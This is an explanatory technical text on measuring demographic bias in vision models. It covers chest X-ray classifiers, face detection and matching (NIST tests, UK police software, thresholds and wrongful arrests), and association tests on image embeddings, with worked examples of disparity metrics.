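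On 666 Stanford images, CheXzero detected three conditions about as well as three radiologists, or better. For each condition, it gave an image showing the condition a higher score than an image without it 92% to 94% of the time. But the gaps between groups in missed cases were larger for CheXzero than for the radiologists. The reported significance levels, as extreme as $10^{-206}$, exaggerate the strength of this evidence. They presumably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, and more resamples would have made them more extreme. Black patients appear in about 5% of the whole Stanford collection. If the 666 images have a similar mix, only about 36 show Black patients, and fewer show Black women with a particular condition.

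The evidence for gaps in CheXzero itself is stronger because it comes from much larger collections. In the Boston data, CheXzero's underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. CheXzero had trained on that collection, but Yang and colleagues found similar disparities in data from Stanford, the NIH and Vietnam. They also tested it on 39,053 Spanish X-rays that physicians had labelled by hand. Of the 48 findings they examined in those X-rays, 31 had a gap of more than 5 points between the sexes, and 45 had a gap of more than 20 points between people aged 18 to 40 and people over 80. The most extreme gaps are the least informative. For example, the largest age gap, 100 points, was for tracheostomy tubes, which appeared in only 163 images and are breathing aids rather than a disease.

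Learning from reports instead of disease labels did not reliably reduce the bias. A network trained on labels had nearly the same overall accuracy as CheXzero. CheXzero's gaps were smaller than that network's on Boston test images, but generally larger on the other four collections.

Neither study rules out the possibility that the gap comes from a different mix of diseases in each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that underdiagnosed patients were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs, so some diseases are probably harder to detect. Suppose a network misses 40% of lesions and 10% of fluid cases in every group. If lesions make up three quarters of the cases in one group and one quarter in another, and fluid makes up the rest, the network will miss 32.5% of cases in the first group and 17.5% in the second. The gap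 disappears when the auditor compares patients with the same disease.

### The group or the photograph

The same problem is harder with photographs of people. Dehdashtian and colleagues contrast photographs with tables of court records, where race has its own column. In a photograph, signs of a person's group are mixed with clothing, activity and surroundings. Auditors can separate these influences only if someone has recorded them for each image, as FHIBE's annotators and subjects did in unusual detail.

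Xiang and colleagues used those records to test models on eight tasks. For seven of the tasks they could score each image separately, so they compared scores by pronoun, skin tone, pose, lighting, country and many other attributes. For each pair of values of an attribute, they ran a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They used a stricter significance threshold to allow for the many comparisons, and reported the significant pair with the largest disparity $D$ for each attribute. The largest of many measured differences tends to be an overestimate, so these figures are better for finding problems than for estimating their size.

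| Task and model | Lowest scores | Highest scores | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face detection, MTCNN | Lying down | Swimming | 0.38 |
| Face detection, MTCNN | Men over 60, skin type V | Men aged 18–29, skin type I | 0.38 |
| Person detection, Faster R-CNN | Hugging | Nobody else in the picture | 0.30 |
| Face detection, MTCNN | African ancestry | Asian ancestry | 0.12 |
| Person detection, Faster R-CNN | Skin type II | Skin type V | 0.10 |

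Pose and physical contact often mattered more than any single demographic attribute. People who are hugging overlap in the picture, which makes it hard for a detector to separate them. The smaller values in the table may look more precise than they are. With ten overlap cut-offs, one person's score can change only in steps of 0.1, and medians just one step apart, such as 0.7 and 0.8, give a $D$ of about 0.12.

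Intersectional groups had the largest demographic disparities. Older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry appeared more often among the worst-served groups, while younger people, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry appeared more often among the best-served. There were many exceptions. In one comparison, the face detector RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with type II skin, while MTCNN did worst on men of European ancestry with type IV skin and best on women of African ancestry with type II skin. An auditor therefore cannot assume that different models will serve the same group worst.

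Some apparent differences between populations probably came from the photographs. Models that outline people did better on pictures from Angola than from Morocco. FHIBE's annotators marked up to 33 points on each body, such as elbows and ankles. The typical Angolan picture had 30 visible points, compared with 25 for Morocco. People in the Angolan pictures also tended to appear larger and closer to the centre of the frame.

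### Modelling the errors

To look for such explanations systematically, Xiang and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict each image's score from its annotations. A decision tree reaches a predicted score through a series of questions, such as whether the person's hair is visible or whether more than 20 body points are visible. The researchers used the forest to find which annotations helped most with the prediction. They then fitted a single tree to those few annotations to see whether each one went with better or worse results, and used 5,000 resamples to estimate the uncertainty.

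They first applied this to face detection, where both detectors did slightly better for people who use she/her than for people who use he/him. Average recall was 0.81 against 0.79 for RetinaFace and 0.69 against 0.66 for MTCNN. For RetinaFace, a lack of visible hair was a significant part of the explanation. Among the men it often meant baldness, which made the face harder to detect, while among the women it usually meant close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear. The annotation was the same in both cases, so the researchers found the difference only by looking at the pictures.

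Face parsing, which labels each pixel as a feature such as skin, hair or nose, was less accurate for older people. The score, which measures overlap with the correct labels, fell from 0.83 for people aged 18 to 29 to 0.79 for those over 60. Xiang and colleagues searched for combinations of annotations that often occurred with low scores, and found that much of the gap came from people with grey or white facial hair.

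Face verification, or face matching, had a larger gap. At a threshold that wrongly accepted 0.1% of pairs of different people, the matcher ArcFace recognised 98% of matching pairs for people who use he/him but only 87% for people who use she/her. The figures were 82% and 60% for the older FaceNet, and 99% and 97% for CurricularFace. The researchers traced the disparity to women's more varied hairstyles. They suggest that a developer could make the matcher less sensitive to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs of women. This is consistent with their finding that ArcFace recognised 66% of matching pairs for both sexes on photographs of actors.

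These gaps can still do harm even when they are due to hair, because the people affected will be bald or have grey beards wherever the model is used. Hair explains how belonging to a group leads to errors, and so what a developer might fix. Camera distance is different, because it can vary between groups in a test set for reasons unrelated to the groups. If a gap disappears when the auditor compares pictures taken at the same distance, the test images may have caused it. But if a product's users also photograph one group from further away, that group will still get more errors.

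FHIBE and FACET gave conflicting results on skin tone in person detection. Faster R-CNN's average recall on FHIBE was 0.92 for the darkest skin type and 0.88 for the lightest, but on FACET it was 0.79 for the darkest and 0.81 for the lightest. A study using only one dataset could have confidently reached the opposite conclusion from a study using only the other. In the error model, the number of visible body points predicted the detector's performance. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at images with many visible points, they found no statistically significant differences between skin tones.

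Most of the disparity therefore probably comes from images in which something hides part of the body. But restricting the analysis leaves fewer images, and a real difference can lose statistical significance just because the sample is smaller. Auditors should check whether the gap itself shrinks, and report its confidence interval. The analysis also relied on FHIBE's annotations, so it explains the FHIBE result more directly than the FACET one.

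All of this evidence is observational, as the researchers acknowledge. A random forest can show that baldness is correlated with missed faces, but something else common to pictures of bald men could be causing the misses. Changing the picture and running the model again gives stronger evidence, and Xiang and colleagues did that with CLIP.

### What FHIBE revealed about CLIP

CLIP first chose among 16 descriptions: four female, four male, four gender-neutral and four that left gender unspecified, such as "a photo of a person." It chose an unspecified description for 69% of people who use he/him but only 38% of people who use she/her, as if a man were the default person. Hairstyle strongly affected the other answers, and CLIP often misgendered men with long hair.

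BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, also gave stereotyped answers. When the researchers asked it about a person's crimes, it gave answers they classed as toxic more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use he/him. They classed any answer containing a listed word, such as "theft" or "assault", as toxic, so the figures mostly reflect how often BLIP-2 accepted the premise that the person had committed a crime.

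CLIP was also more likely to choose a rural description for people of African or Asian ancestry. This result is hard to interpret because FHIBE does not record whether a setting is rural or urban, and the settings may really differ between groups. FHIBE does record whether each picture was taken indoors or outdoors, so the researchers could check CLIP's answers, then black out the person and test again. Without the person, CLIP recognised indoor scenes more accurately and outdoor scenes less accurately. The presence of a person had apparently made CLIP more likely to classify a picture as outdoors, and this effect was strongest for people of African ancestry.

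## Measuring unequal errors in face matching

A face matcher can make two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. An operator can lower one rate by adjusting the match threshold, but this raises the other, so a group's error rates mean little unless the auditor knows the threshold used.

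### One threshold, different error rates

A matcher accepts a pair of photographs if the similarity score of their embeddings reaches a threshold. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people in group A follow a bell curve with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.06. A threshold of 0.306 is about 4.27 standard deviations above that average, and roughly 1 pair in 100,000 reaches it. If group B's curve has the same shape but an average of 0.09, the threshold is only 3.6 standard deviations above the average, and about 16 pairs in 100,000 reach it. The shift of 0.04 makes false matches about 16 times as common. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but operators set thresholds far out in the tail, where a small shift in the average has a large effect on the false match rate.

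The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests matchers that vendors submit. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) points out that the vast majority of real systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody. Most academic studies instead compare groups' FNMRs at equal FMRs. In the example, such a study would use thresholds of 0.306 for group A and 0.346 for group B, and its results would not show the 16-fold difference. An audit of a working system should report both error rates for every group at the threshold the system uses.

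### What causes each error, and whom it harms

False non-matches depend strongly on image quality. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the web page for its current tests, gives two examples of how poor photography can cause differences between groups. Weak lighting can under-expose people with dark skin, and strong lighting can over-expose people with fair skin. A camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people photographs them from an angle.

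False matches also occur with excellent photographs, mainly because two people's faces are similar. Their rates differ between groups when a matcher gives higher scores to pairs of different people from one group than to such pairs from another. According to NIST, this can happen if the training images include too few people from the first group. Better cameras may therefore fix a gap in missed matches without changing the gap in false matches.

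The harm from an error depends on how the system is used. If a phone rejects its owner's face, the owner can try again, but a false match lets a stranger unlock it. In a police search, a false match can make an innocent person a suspect, and a missed match may help a guilty person avoid being identified. Grother and colleagues note that impostors almost never try to get through some access systems. For those systems, only the false non-match rate (FNMR) matters.

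### What NIST found

For the 2019 report, Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The pictures came from US police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels, so for the rest the researchers used country of birth instead, and included only 24 countries that have had relatively little long-distance immigration.

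False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe, but several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. On the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had higher rates than men across algorithms and datasets, and children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

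Rates of missed matches usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and the pattern changed with the photographs. On mugshots, which police take with standardised lighting and cameras, Black and white Americans had the lowest rates. On the poorer border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. This supports NIST's view that photography causes much of the difference in missed matches, though the two sets also contain different people.

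Matchers have improved much since then, but the ratios between groups' error rates remain large. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* analyses NIST's figures from March 2025. The best algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, 358 times the rate. On average across the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. Some vendors' newer versions had smaller gaps than their older ones, while others' had larger gaps. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (September 2026) reported that the differences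 persisted in NIST's newest results.

The 358-fold ratio is the least reliable of these figures because it compares the two most extreme of 50 groups (five regions, five age bands and two sexes). Wrong names on photographs can also inflate the measured FMR. If 1 in 10,000 pairs labelled as two people really showed one person, a perfect matcher would appear to have an FMR of 10 in 100,000. The Federation of American Scientists also quotes the chief scientist of a large face recognition company, who says the ratio between racial groups is about 1.5 in practice. He has an interest in a low number and gave it in private correspondence, so outsiders cannot check it.

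NIST's choice of thresholds can also lead readers to misinterpret its figures. It sets each threshold to give an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000, yet even the Eastern European men in the example above had a rate of nearly 7 in 100,000. The group figures cover only pairs of the same sex, age band and region, while the overall rate presumably includes pairs of less similar people, who are easier to tell apart. NIST calculates FNMRs at a stricter threshold, with an overall FMR of 1 in 100,000, so its FMR and FNMR tables describe each system at different settings.

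### Summarising many groups in one number

With 50 groups per algorithm, NIST needs summaries of how much their FMRs differ. If five groups have FMRs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in 100,000, the worst rate is 16 times the best. The arithmetic mean is 6.2, and the worst rate is 2.6 times that. NIST also uses the geometric mean $g$, the fifth root of the product of the five rates. This gives $g=(1\times2\times4\times8\times16)^{1/5}=4$, and the worst rate is 4 times $g$.

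Another of NIST's measures takes all the groups into account instead of only the worst. For rates $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is the average distance from $g$ on a logarithmic scale:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\log_{10}\frac{x_i}{g}\right|$$

The five distances are 0.60, 0.30, 0, 0.30 and 0.60, so the average is 0.36. A value of 1 would mean that the rates typically differ from $g$ by a factor of ten.

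The last measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024), a study of voice recognition, gives the version with a correction for small numbers of groups:

$$G=\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the arithmetic mean. The differences add up to 144 when each pair counts in both directions, so $G=\tfrac{5}{4}\times\tfrac{144}{310}=0.58$. A value of 0 means equal rates, and 1 means that one group has all the errors. NIST's web page describes the coefficient as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean, without the 2 in the denominator. As written, that would give 1.16 over the ten pairs, so it helps to check the formula before comparing Gini values from two reports.

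Other researchers combine both kinds of error in one score. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate is 1 minus a weighted sum of the largest difference in FMR and the largest difference in FNMR. With equal weights, FNMRs of 1% and 3%, and the five FMRs above, the score is 0.9899. Removing the whole 16-fold difference in false matches would raise it only to 0.9900, because the FMRs are so small. In *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022), Howard and colleagues proposed GARBE, a weighted average of the Gini coefficients for the two error rates. Gini coefficients measure relative differences, so small error rates do not hide them in this way. They also showed that GARBE can be manipulated by merging groups. Error counts of 5, 5 and 10 give a Gini of 0.25, but merging the first two groups gives counts of 10 and 10, and a Gini of 0. They recommend publishing the groups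 and their sizes along with the result.

According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), these efforts contributed to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, on reporting how biometric performance varies between groups. Even with a standard, the measures can disagree. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners showing that no single measure is reliable. Adding an invented second matcher to the example shows how badly the measures can conflict.

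| FMRs in 100,000 | Matcher 1: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Matcher 2: 1, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst ÷ best | 16 | 20 |
| Worst ÷ arithmetic mean | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Average log distance | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Matcher 2 makes more errors for four of the groups and no fewer for the fifth, yet it scores better on three of the five measures. All five measures would stay the same if every error rate rose tenfold. A buyer should therefore ask for the error rates and use the measures only to decide which matchers to look at more closely.

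### From pairs to searches

Police usually search a database for an unknown face instead of comparing two photographs. If a search consists of $N$ independent comparisons with people who aren't the person in the picture, the chance of at least one false match is:

$$1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N$$

When a system searches 10,000 faces, a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000 gives a false hit in about 10% of searches, and an FMR of 16 in 100,000 gives one in about 80%. The ratio between the groups falls from 16 for the FMR to about 8 for searches, because the share of searches with a false hit cannot exceed 100%. But the difference between them grows from 15 in 100,000 comparisons to about 70 in 100 searches.

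The calculation assumes that everyone in the database belongs to the same group as the person in the picture. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 do, and false matches with other groups are rare enough to ignore, the 80% falls to about 15%. The makeup of the database was one of the points in dispute when the American Civil Liberties Union reported that Amazon's matcher had wrongly linked 28 members of the US Congress, disproportionately people of colour, to people in mugshots. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Amazon replied that the mix of people in the mugshot collection could have caused the bias, and that the testers had used the default threshold of 80% instead of the 99% it recommended for police. The union answered that such an inaccurate default setting is itself dangerous.

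Some search software doesn't compare every pair of faces, so NIST advises testing it separately. In 2019, a few very accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches between groups. Some investigators set no similarity threshold and ask for a fixed number of faces, such as the 50 most similar. Every search for someone who isn't in the database then returns 50 wrong people, whatever that person's group, and the outcome depends on the officer who reviews them.

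### The UK police database

British police search about 19 million custody photographs with software from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of that software for the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. The testers photographed 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them in a set of about 180,000 images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the set included the volunteer's own photograph, and the software ranked it first in all but three when no threshold was applied. Another 3,914 searches were run without the volunteer's photograph in the set, so any candidate above the threshold was a false match.

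| Searches (%) at threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False candidate, Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| False candidate, Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| False candidate, white women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Right person found, Black women | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.0 | 90.1 |
| Right person found, Black men | 99.9 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 95.3 | 83.0 |
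| Right person found, white women | 99.5 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 96.8 | 92.1 |

The size of the bias depends heavily on the threshold. Black women had about 5 times as many false candidates as white women at 0.70 and about 100 times as many at 0.80, while at 0.90 neither group had any. The hundredfold figure, which newspapers reported, is imprecise because it may rest on a single error. If the testers ran about the same number of searches for each volunteer, the 0.1% rate for white women amounts to roughly one search in 800. The gap itself is not in doubt, since about one search in ten for a Black woman returned a false candidate at 0.80.

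The innocent people these errors affect are those in the database, and most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the search photograph. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who the top false candidates would be at a threshold of 0.70 if the search photographs had the same mix of people as UK arrests. White men would be the largest group, at 29%, although they account for 69% of the arrests used in the calculation. Black women would make up 9% of the top false candidates but account for only 1% of the arrests.

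Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, over a year before the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The chiefs ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained about losing leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

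Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false candidate and reduced correct matches by only 8 percentage points, which suggests that many of the lost leads were wrong. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. Stills from security cameras get lower scores even for the right person, so the higher threshold probably removed some correct leads too.

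The Home Office and police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the operational setting, over 99% of searches for a person in the database find that person. In the laboratory's figures, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the set returned a false candidate. The *Summary* says this happens "in a limited set of circumstances".

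The same laboratory tested the intended replacement, made by the French company Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the software found everyone and returned no false candidates in any group over a wide range of thresholds. It did much better than Cognitec's software, whose tested version dates from 2020, but a test with volunteers cannot rule out errors in use. If about 590 searches were for Black women, as in the Cognitec test, the true error rate for them could still be as high as about 0.5%.

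### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches by March 2026, most of them of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face to his photograph. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance video was visibly not pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee was also among those wrongly jailed.

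These cases cannot show how much the software's bias contributed. There are only nine, and Black people would be over-represented among false matches even with equal FMRs if police searched for them more often or held more of their photographs. Police also made arrests on evidence too weak to justify them. A false match is especially persuasive because the software picks the most similar face out of thousands or millions, so an officer checking it by eye will see a real resemblance.

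The Home Office relies on such checks and says that officers must always look for other evidence. UK police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story, gives reason to doubt that the checks are reliable. Police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some did too little to confirm one before acting.

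### Disputed causes

Hair explains missed matches better than false ones. The FHIBE tests linked women's missed matches to their more varied hairstyles, and Albiero, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology* (2022). When they used photographs of men and women with the same amount of visible face, women's higher FNMR largely disappeared. For false matches, they proposed instead that two women's faces tend to be more alike than two men's.

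The evidence that skin tone causes racial differences in face matching errors is weak, although most people assume it does. *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race and Skin Tone* (Krishnapriya, Albiero and colleagues, 2020) reports a higher FMR for African Americans at a fixed threshold, but no clear sign that darker skin caused it. Exposure may matter more. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero, Bowyer and colleagues, 2023) reports more false matches when both photographs were too dark or both too bright, since such pictures contain less facial detail, and recommends adjusting the light for each person. However, neither skin tone nor exposure easily explains the UK results, in which Black women had about 25 times as many false candidates as Black men at a threshold of 0.80.

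The low FMRs of some Chinese algorithms on East Asian faces point to training data as a cause of unequal errors. They also undermine the idea that some groups' faces are simply more alike, because a matcher's similarity scores depend on which differences it has learned to detect. A network trained on few East Asian faces will give them similar embeddings. The difference between the sexes is harder to explain. It appears in algorithms from many countries, which would be expected if women's faces really were more alike, but developers everywhere may also have trained on more images of men than of women. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early collection, 77.5% of the images show men. Experiments with gender-balanced training sets can help separate the two explanations.

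### A different threshold for each group

If one threshold gives groups different FMRs, an obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. In the example at the start of this section, raising group B's threshold from 0.306 to 0.346 would reduce its FMR from 16 to 1 in 100,000. The effect on its FNMR depends on the scores for two photographs of the same person. If these average 0.60 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the higher threshold raises group B's FNMR from 0.16% to 0.55%. If they instead average 0.64 in group B, with the same standard deviation, its FNMR at the higher threshold is 0.16%, the same as group A's, and the separate thresholds equalise both errors.

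The Cognitec software is closer to the bad case. To keep false candidates to about 0.1% of searches, police could use a threshold of 0.80 for white women and would find 98.6% of the white women in the database. For Black women even 0.85 is too low, and at 0.90 the software finds only 90.1%. Separate thresholds would largely replace an inequality in false matches with one in missed matches. That may still be an improvement in police work, where a false match can harm an innocent person, but at a passport gate it would mean more delays for Black women.

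Separate thresholds also require group labels. A passport records sex and age but not ethnicity, and ethnic origin is sensitive data under EU law. Broad labels would work badly, because a threshold strict enough for Black women would make the software miss many more Black men, who already have few false candidates at 0.80. The operator would also need a rule for pairs whose recorded groups differ. People may reasonably object to a state openly applying a different standard to them because of their race, even to protect them.

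A single threshold already treats groups differently in practice, only less visibly, which is the best reply to that last objection. A stricter threshold for everybody avoids explicit racial rules, but the share of Black men found by the Cognitec software would fall to 83%. Search systems may not need group labels, because, as Grother and colleagues note, the software can use the database itself to reduce group differences. For instance, it could lower a photograph's scores if the photograph resembles unusually many people in the database. That would correct for some of the shift between groups, though it would work less well for groups with few people in the database.

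## Measuring stereotyped associations in the features

Auditors look for association bias in the embeddings because error rates do not reveal it. An encoder may, for example, place pictures of men closer to pictures of offices, and pictures of women closer to pictures of homes. The simplest test needs only an image encoder and a few dozen pictures. Other tests need a text encoder, a collection to search, or the labels in the training data.

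### Comparing pictures with pictures

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people pair, say, flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted it for encoders. Their Image Embedding Association Test uses two target sets of pictures, $X$ and $Y$ (men and women, for example), and two attribute sets, $A$ and $B$ (careers and family life). Each target picture $w$ gets a score:

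$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A photograph with an average cosine similarity of 0.30 to the career pictures and 0.25 to the family pictures scores 0.05. The effect size is the difference between the two target sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

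If the target sets are equally large, $d$ always lies between −2 and 2.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the result. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in $X$ minus the sum in $Y$. The auditor pools the target pictures, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of splits that give a higher value than the original sets. Because the test is one-sided, a strong association in the unexpected direction gives a p-value near 1, which readers can easily mistake for no association.

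Steed and Caliskan ran 15 such tests on iGPT and SimCLRv2, two encoders trained on ImageNet without labels. They replaced the words in the human test with pictures, mostly from Google Image Search, such as sunsets for "pleasant" and morgues for "unpleasant". In eight tests, at least one encoder had the same association as people, with a p-value below 0.1. Chance alone would produce about three such results if the tests were independent. Both encoders associated men with careers and women with family, with effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.74.

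That test used 40 pictures of each sex, but many others used fewer than ten per group. With six pictures per group, random splits typically give effect sizes of about 0.6 in either direction, compared with about 0.2 for 40 pictures. The test of whether European Americans or African Americans were closer to pleasant pictures used six pictures of each group. Its results, −0.62 and −0.57, are therefore compatible with no association, a reversed one, or a modest one in the expected direction.

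Steed and Caliskan also checked how often the method gives false positives. They shuffled the pictures in the flower and insect test 1,000 times, and 10.3% of the shuffled sets passed the 10% significance threshold, close to the 10% expected by chance. This confirms that the p-values are accurate, but it doesn't show that the pictures represent the intended concepts. For example, iGPT associated lighter faces with pleasant pictures, with an effect size of 1.26. It learned by predicting pixels in images only 32 pixels wide, so dark faces may have resembled pictures of morgues partly because both were dark. Steed and Caliskan used several pictures per word and plain backgrounds to limit such effects.

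Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, ran the same 15 tests on six other models. The table combines some of their effect sizes with those of Steed and Caliskan. A positive number means the encoder had the association usually found in people.

| Association | iGPT | SimCLRv2 | BEiT | ViT-MAE | ViT-MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
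| Men with career, women with family | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 1.41 |
| Flowers with pleasant, insects with unpleasant | 0.34 | 1.69 | −1.02 | −1.15 | 1.68 |
| European Americans with pleasant, African Americans with unpleasant | −0.62 | −0.57 | 1.28 | −0.81 | 1.10 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86 | 1.38 | −1.58 | −1.30 | 0.77 |
| The same, with modern tools and weapons | 0.88 | 1.28 | 0.56 | −1.31 | 0.14 |

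The career association is the only one in the table with the same sign in every encoder. BEiT and ViT-MAE have opposite racial associations even though both were trained on the same dataset, so an auditor cannot infer an encoder's associations from its training images alone.

Steed and Caliskan included a test comparing flowers with insects as a check, because nearly everybody finds flowers more pleasant. BEiT and ViT-MAE associated insects with pleasantness more than flowers, and with 35 pictures of each, chance is not a credible explanation. Either these encoders hardly represent pleasantness, or the "pleasant" pictures have something else in common with the insect pictures. Either possibility makes the encoders' racial results on pleasantness hard to interpret.

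The result of the weapon test can depend on which objects are pictured. BEiT's effect size changed from −1.58 to 0.56 when newer objects replaced outdated ones such as a cutlass. An auditor should therefore run the flower test first, repeat each test with a second set of attribute pictures, and be sceptical of any association that changes with the set. The embeddings should also come from the layer that the product uses. Researchers often choose the layer that works best for classification, which in iGPT is near the 20th of 48.

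### Comparing words with pictures

With a model such as CLIP, which also has a text encoder, an auditor can write "doctor" instead of looking for pictures that represent the idea. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* measures the association between a concept $c$ and gender with a standardised difference:

$$d(c)=\frac{\mu_F-\mu_M}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu_F$ is the average cosine similarity between the concept's text embedding and a set of images of women, $\mu_M$ is the same average for a set of images of men, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the similarities across both sets combined.

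Suppose the text "nurse" has cosine similarities of 0.26 and 0.24 with two pictures of women, and 0.22 and 0.20 with two pictures of men. The averages are 0.25 and 0.21, and the population standard deviation of the four values is 0.0224, so $d$ is 0.04/0.0224, or about 1.8. Some software uses the sample standard deviation instead, which would give about 1.5 here but makes little difference with thousands of images.

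The measure shows how cleanly the two sets separate, not how far apart they are. Similarities of 0.2306 and 0.2302 for the women and 0.2298 and 0.2294 for the men also give 1.8, although the gap between the averages is a fiftieth as large. A gap that small would change a zero-shot label only if two labels were almost tied.

The result also depends on which images and words are used. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used three sets of images and two lists of words, and its estimate of how closely CLIP's associations follow the training data varied with both. Auditors should use images that resemble those the product will handle, and choose the word list before anyone sees the results.

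### Who appears in search results

People who search a photo library see only the highest-ranked pictures, so a moderate average association can have a large effect. Suppose a large collection has equal numbers of pictures of men and women, and the pictures' similarities to the query "an ambitious person" follow two bell curves of the same width, with the men's average half a standard deviation higher. Men would then make up about 85% of the top thousandth of the results.

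Skew@K compares a group's share of the top $K$ results with a target share:

$$\mathrm{Skew}_g@K=\ln\frac{\text{share of group }g\text{ in the top }K}{\text{target share of group }g}$$

MaxSkew@K is the highest skew for any group. If 8 of the top 10 images for "doctor" show men and the target is half, the skew is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for men and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for women, so MaxSkew is 0.47. With a target of 60% men, perhaps because 60% of the doctors in the collection are men, MaxSkew would be 0.29. Chance also matters with so few images. If the model picked ten images at random from a large balanced collection, at least eight would show the same sex about 11% of the time.

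MaxSkew ignores the order within the top $K$. Normalised discounted KL divergence (NDKL) takes it into account by checking the balance after every result:

$$\mathrm{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i\,\Vert\,Q),\qquad Z=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $P_i$ is the mix of groups in the first $i$ results, $Q$ is the target mix, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i\Vert Q)=\sum_g P_i(g)\ln\frac{P_i(g)}{Q(g)}$, which is zero when the two mixes match. Early results get more weight. With a target of half men and half women, the order man, man, woman, woman has an NDKL of 0.45, and man, woman, man, woman has 0.28, while MaxSkew is 0 for both. The alternating order still scores above zero because the first picture can show only one group. NDKL doesn't show which group comes first, so auditors should also report the groups' shares.

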